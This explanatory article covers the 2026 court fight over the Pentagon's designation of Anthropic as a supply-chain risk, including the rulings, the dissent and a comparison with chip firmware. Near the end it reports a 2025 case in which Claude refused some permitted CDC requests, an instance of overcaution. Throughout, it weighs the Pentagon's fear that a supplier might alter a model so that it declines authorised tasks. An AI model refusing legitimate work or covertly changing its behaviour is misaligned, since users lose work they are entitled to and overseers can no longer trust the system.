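The US government has itself argued that a supplier can have too much power over equipment it has delivered. The supplier was Anthropic, and American intelligence and defence agencies had been using its AI model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

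On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its appeal brief. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

The California court ruled first, on 27 August. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found nothing to support this. Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it had delivered it. It also couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. A delivered model doesn't change, and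 because Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, it has to train a complete replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it.

Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that an official had told the company "we are very close here" about a new contract the day after Hegseth designated it a threat.

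By then the government had mostly dropped its claim about backdoors and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it. Lin wasn't persuaded, but this argument is harder to answer because it concerns the next version, not the installed one. The appeals court in Washington was more receptive. When it refused in April to suspend the second designation, it noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) asked the two sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

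On 25 September a federal court voted two to one to uphold the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it wouldn't do tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

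The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the law targeted hostile states and other saboteurs. The majority held that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant subversion by deception. She warned that any contractor able and willing to enforce its contract terms would now count as a risk. This account comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary instead of the law's history.

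Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

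The two courts applied different laws, and their views of the technology conflict less than their verdicts do. Anthropic can't change a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it designs the next version. There is no evidence that it has ever used this position to sabotage a customer. The closest incident was in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

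The Pentagon could keep using the version it had tested, and Hegseth said it had many other vendors to choose from. The dispute was riskier for the supplier, Anthropic, which told the California court that the full restrictions could cost it between half and all of its revenue from Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026.

People who use Anthropic's models over the internet have less protection against losing access than the Pentagon does. In June 2026 the company shut off access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them, as Masnick (2026) described on the website Techdirt. The government didn't need control over customers' hardware, because Anthropic could stop serving the models from the machines they ran on.

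Nvidia similarly can't reach an isolated GPU, but it writes the firmware that the owner will want next year. The comparison is weaker on testing, because a language model is unpredictable even when nobody has tampered with it, whereas an owner can at least check a chip's arithmetic against another chip's. The comparison also fails on bargaining power, because the Pentagon could threaten its supplier with ruin, but a small foreign company that depends on Nvidia can't do the same to Nvidia.

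If motive doesn't matter, the Washington ruling could affect proposals to license chips, because a chip that needs its maker's permission to keep running might count as a supply-chain risk when the Pentagon buys it. The US government might then require operating licences in chips sold to other countries while refusing to accept them in the chips it buys itself.
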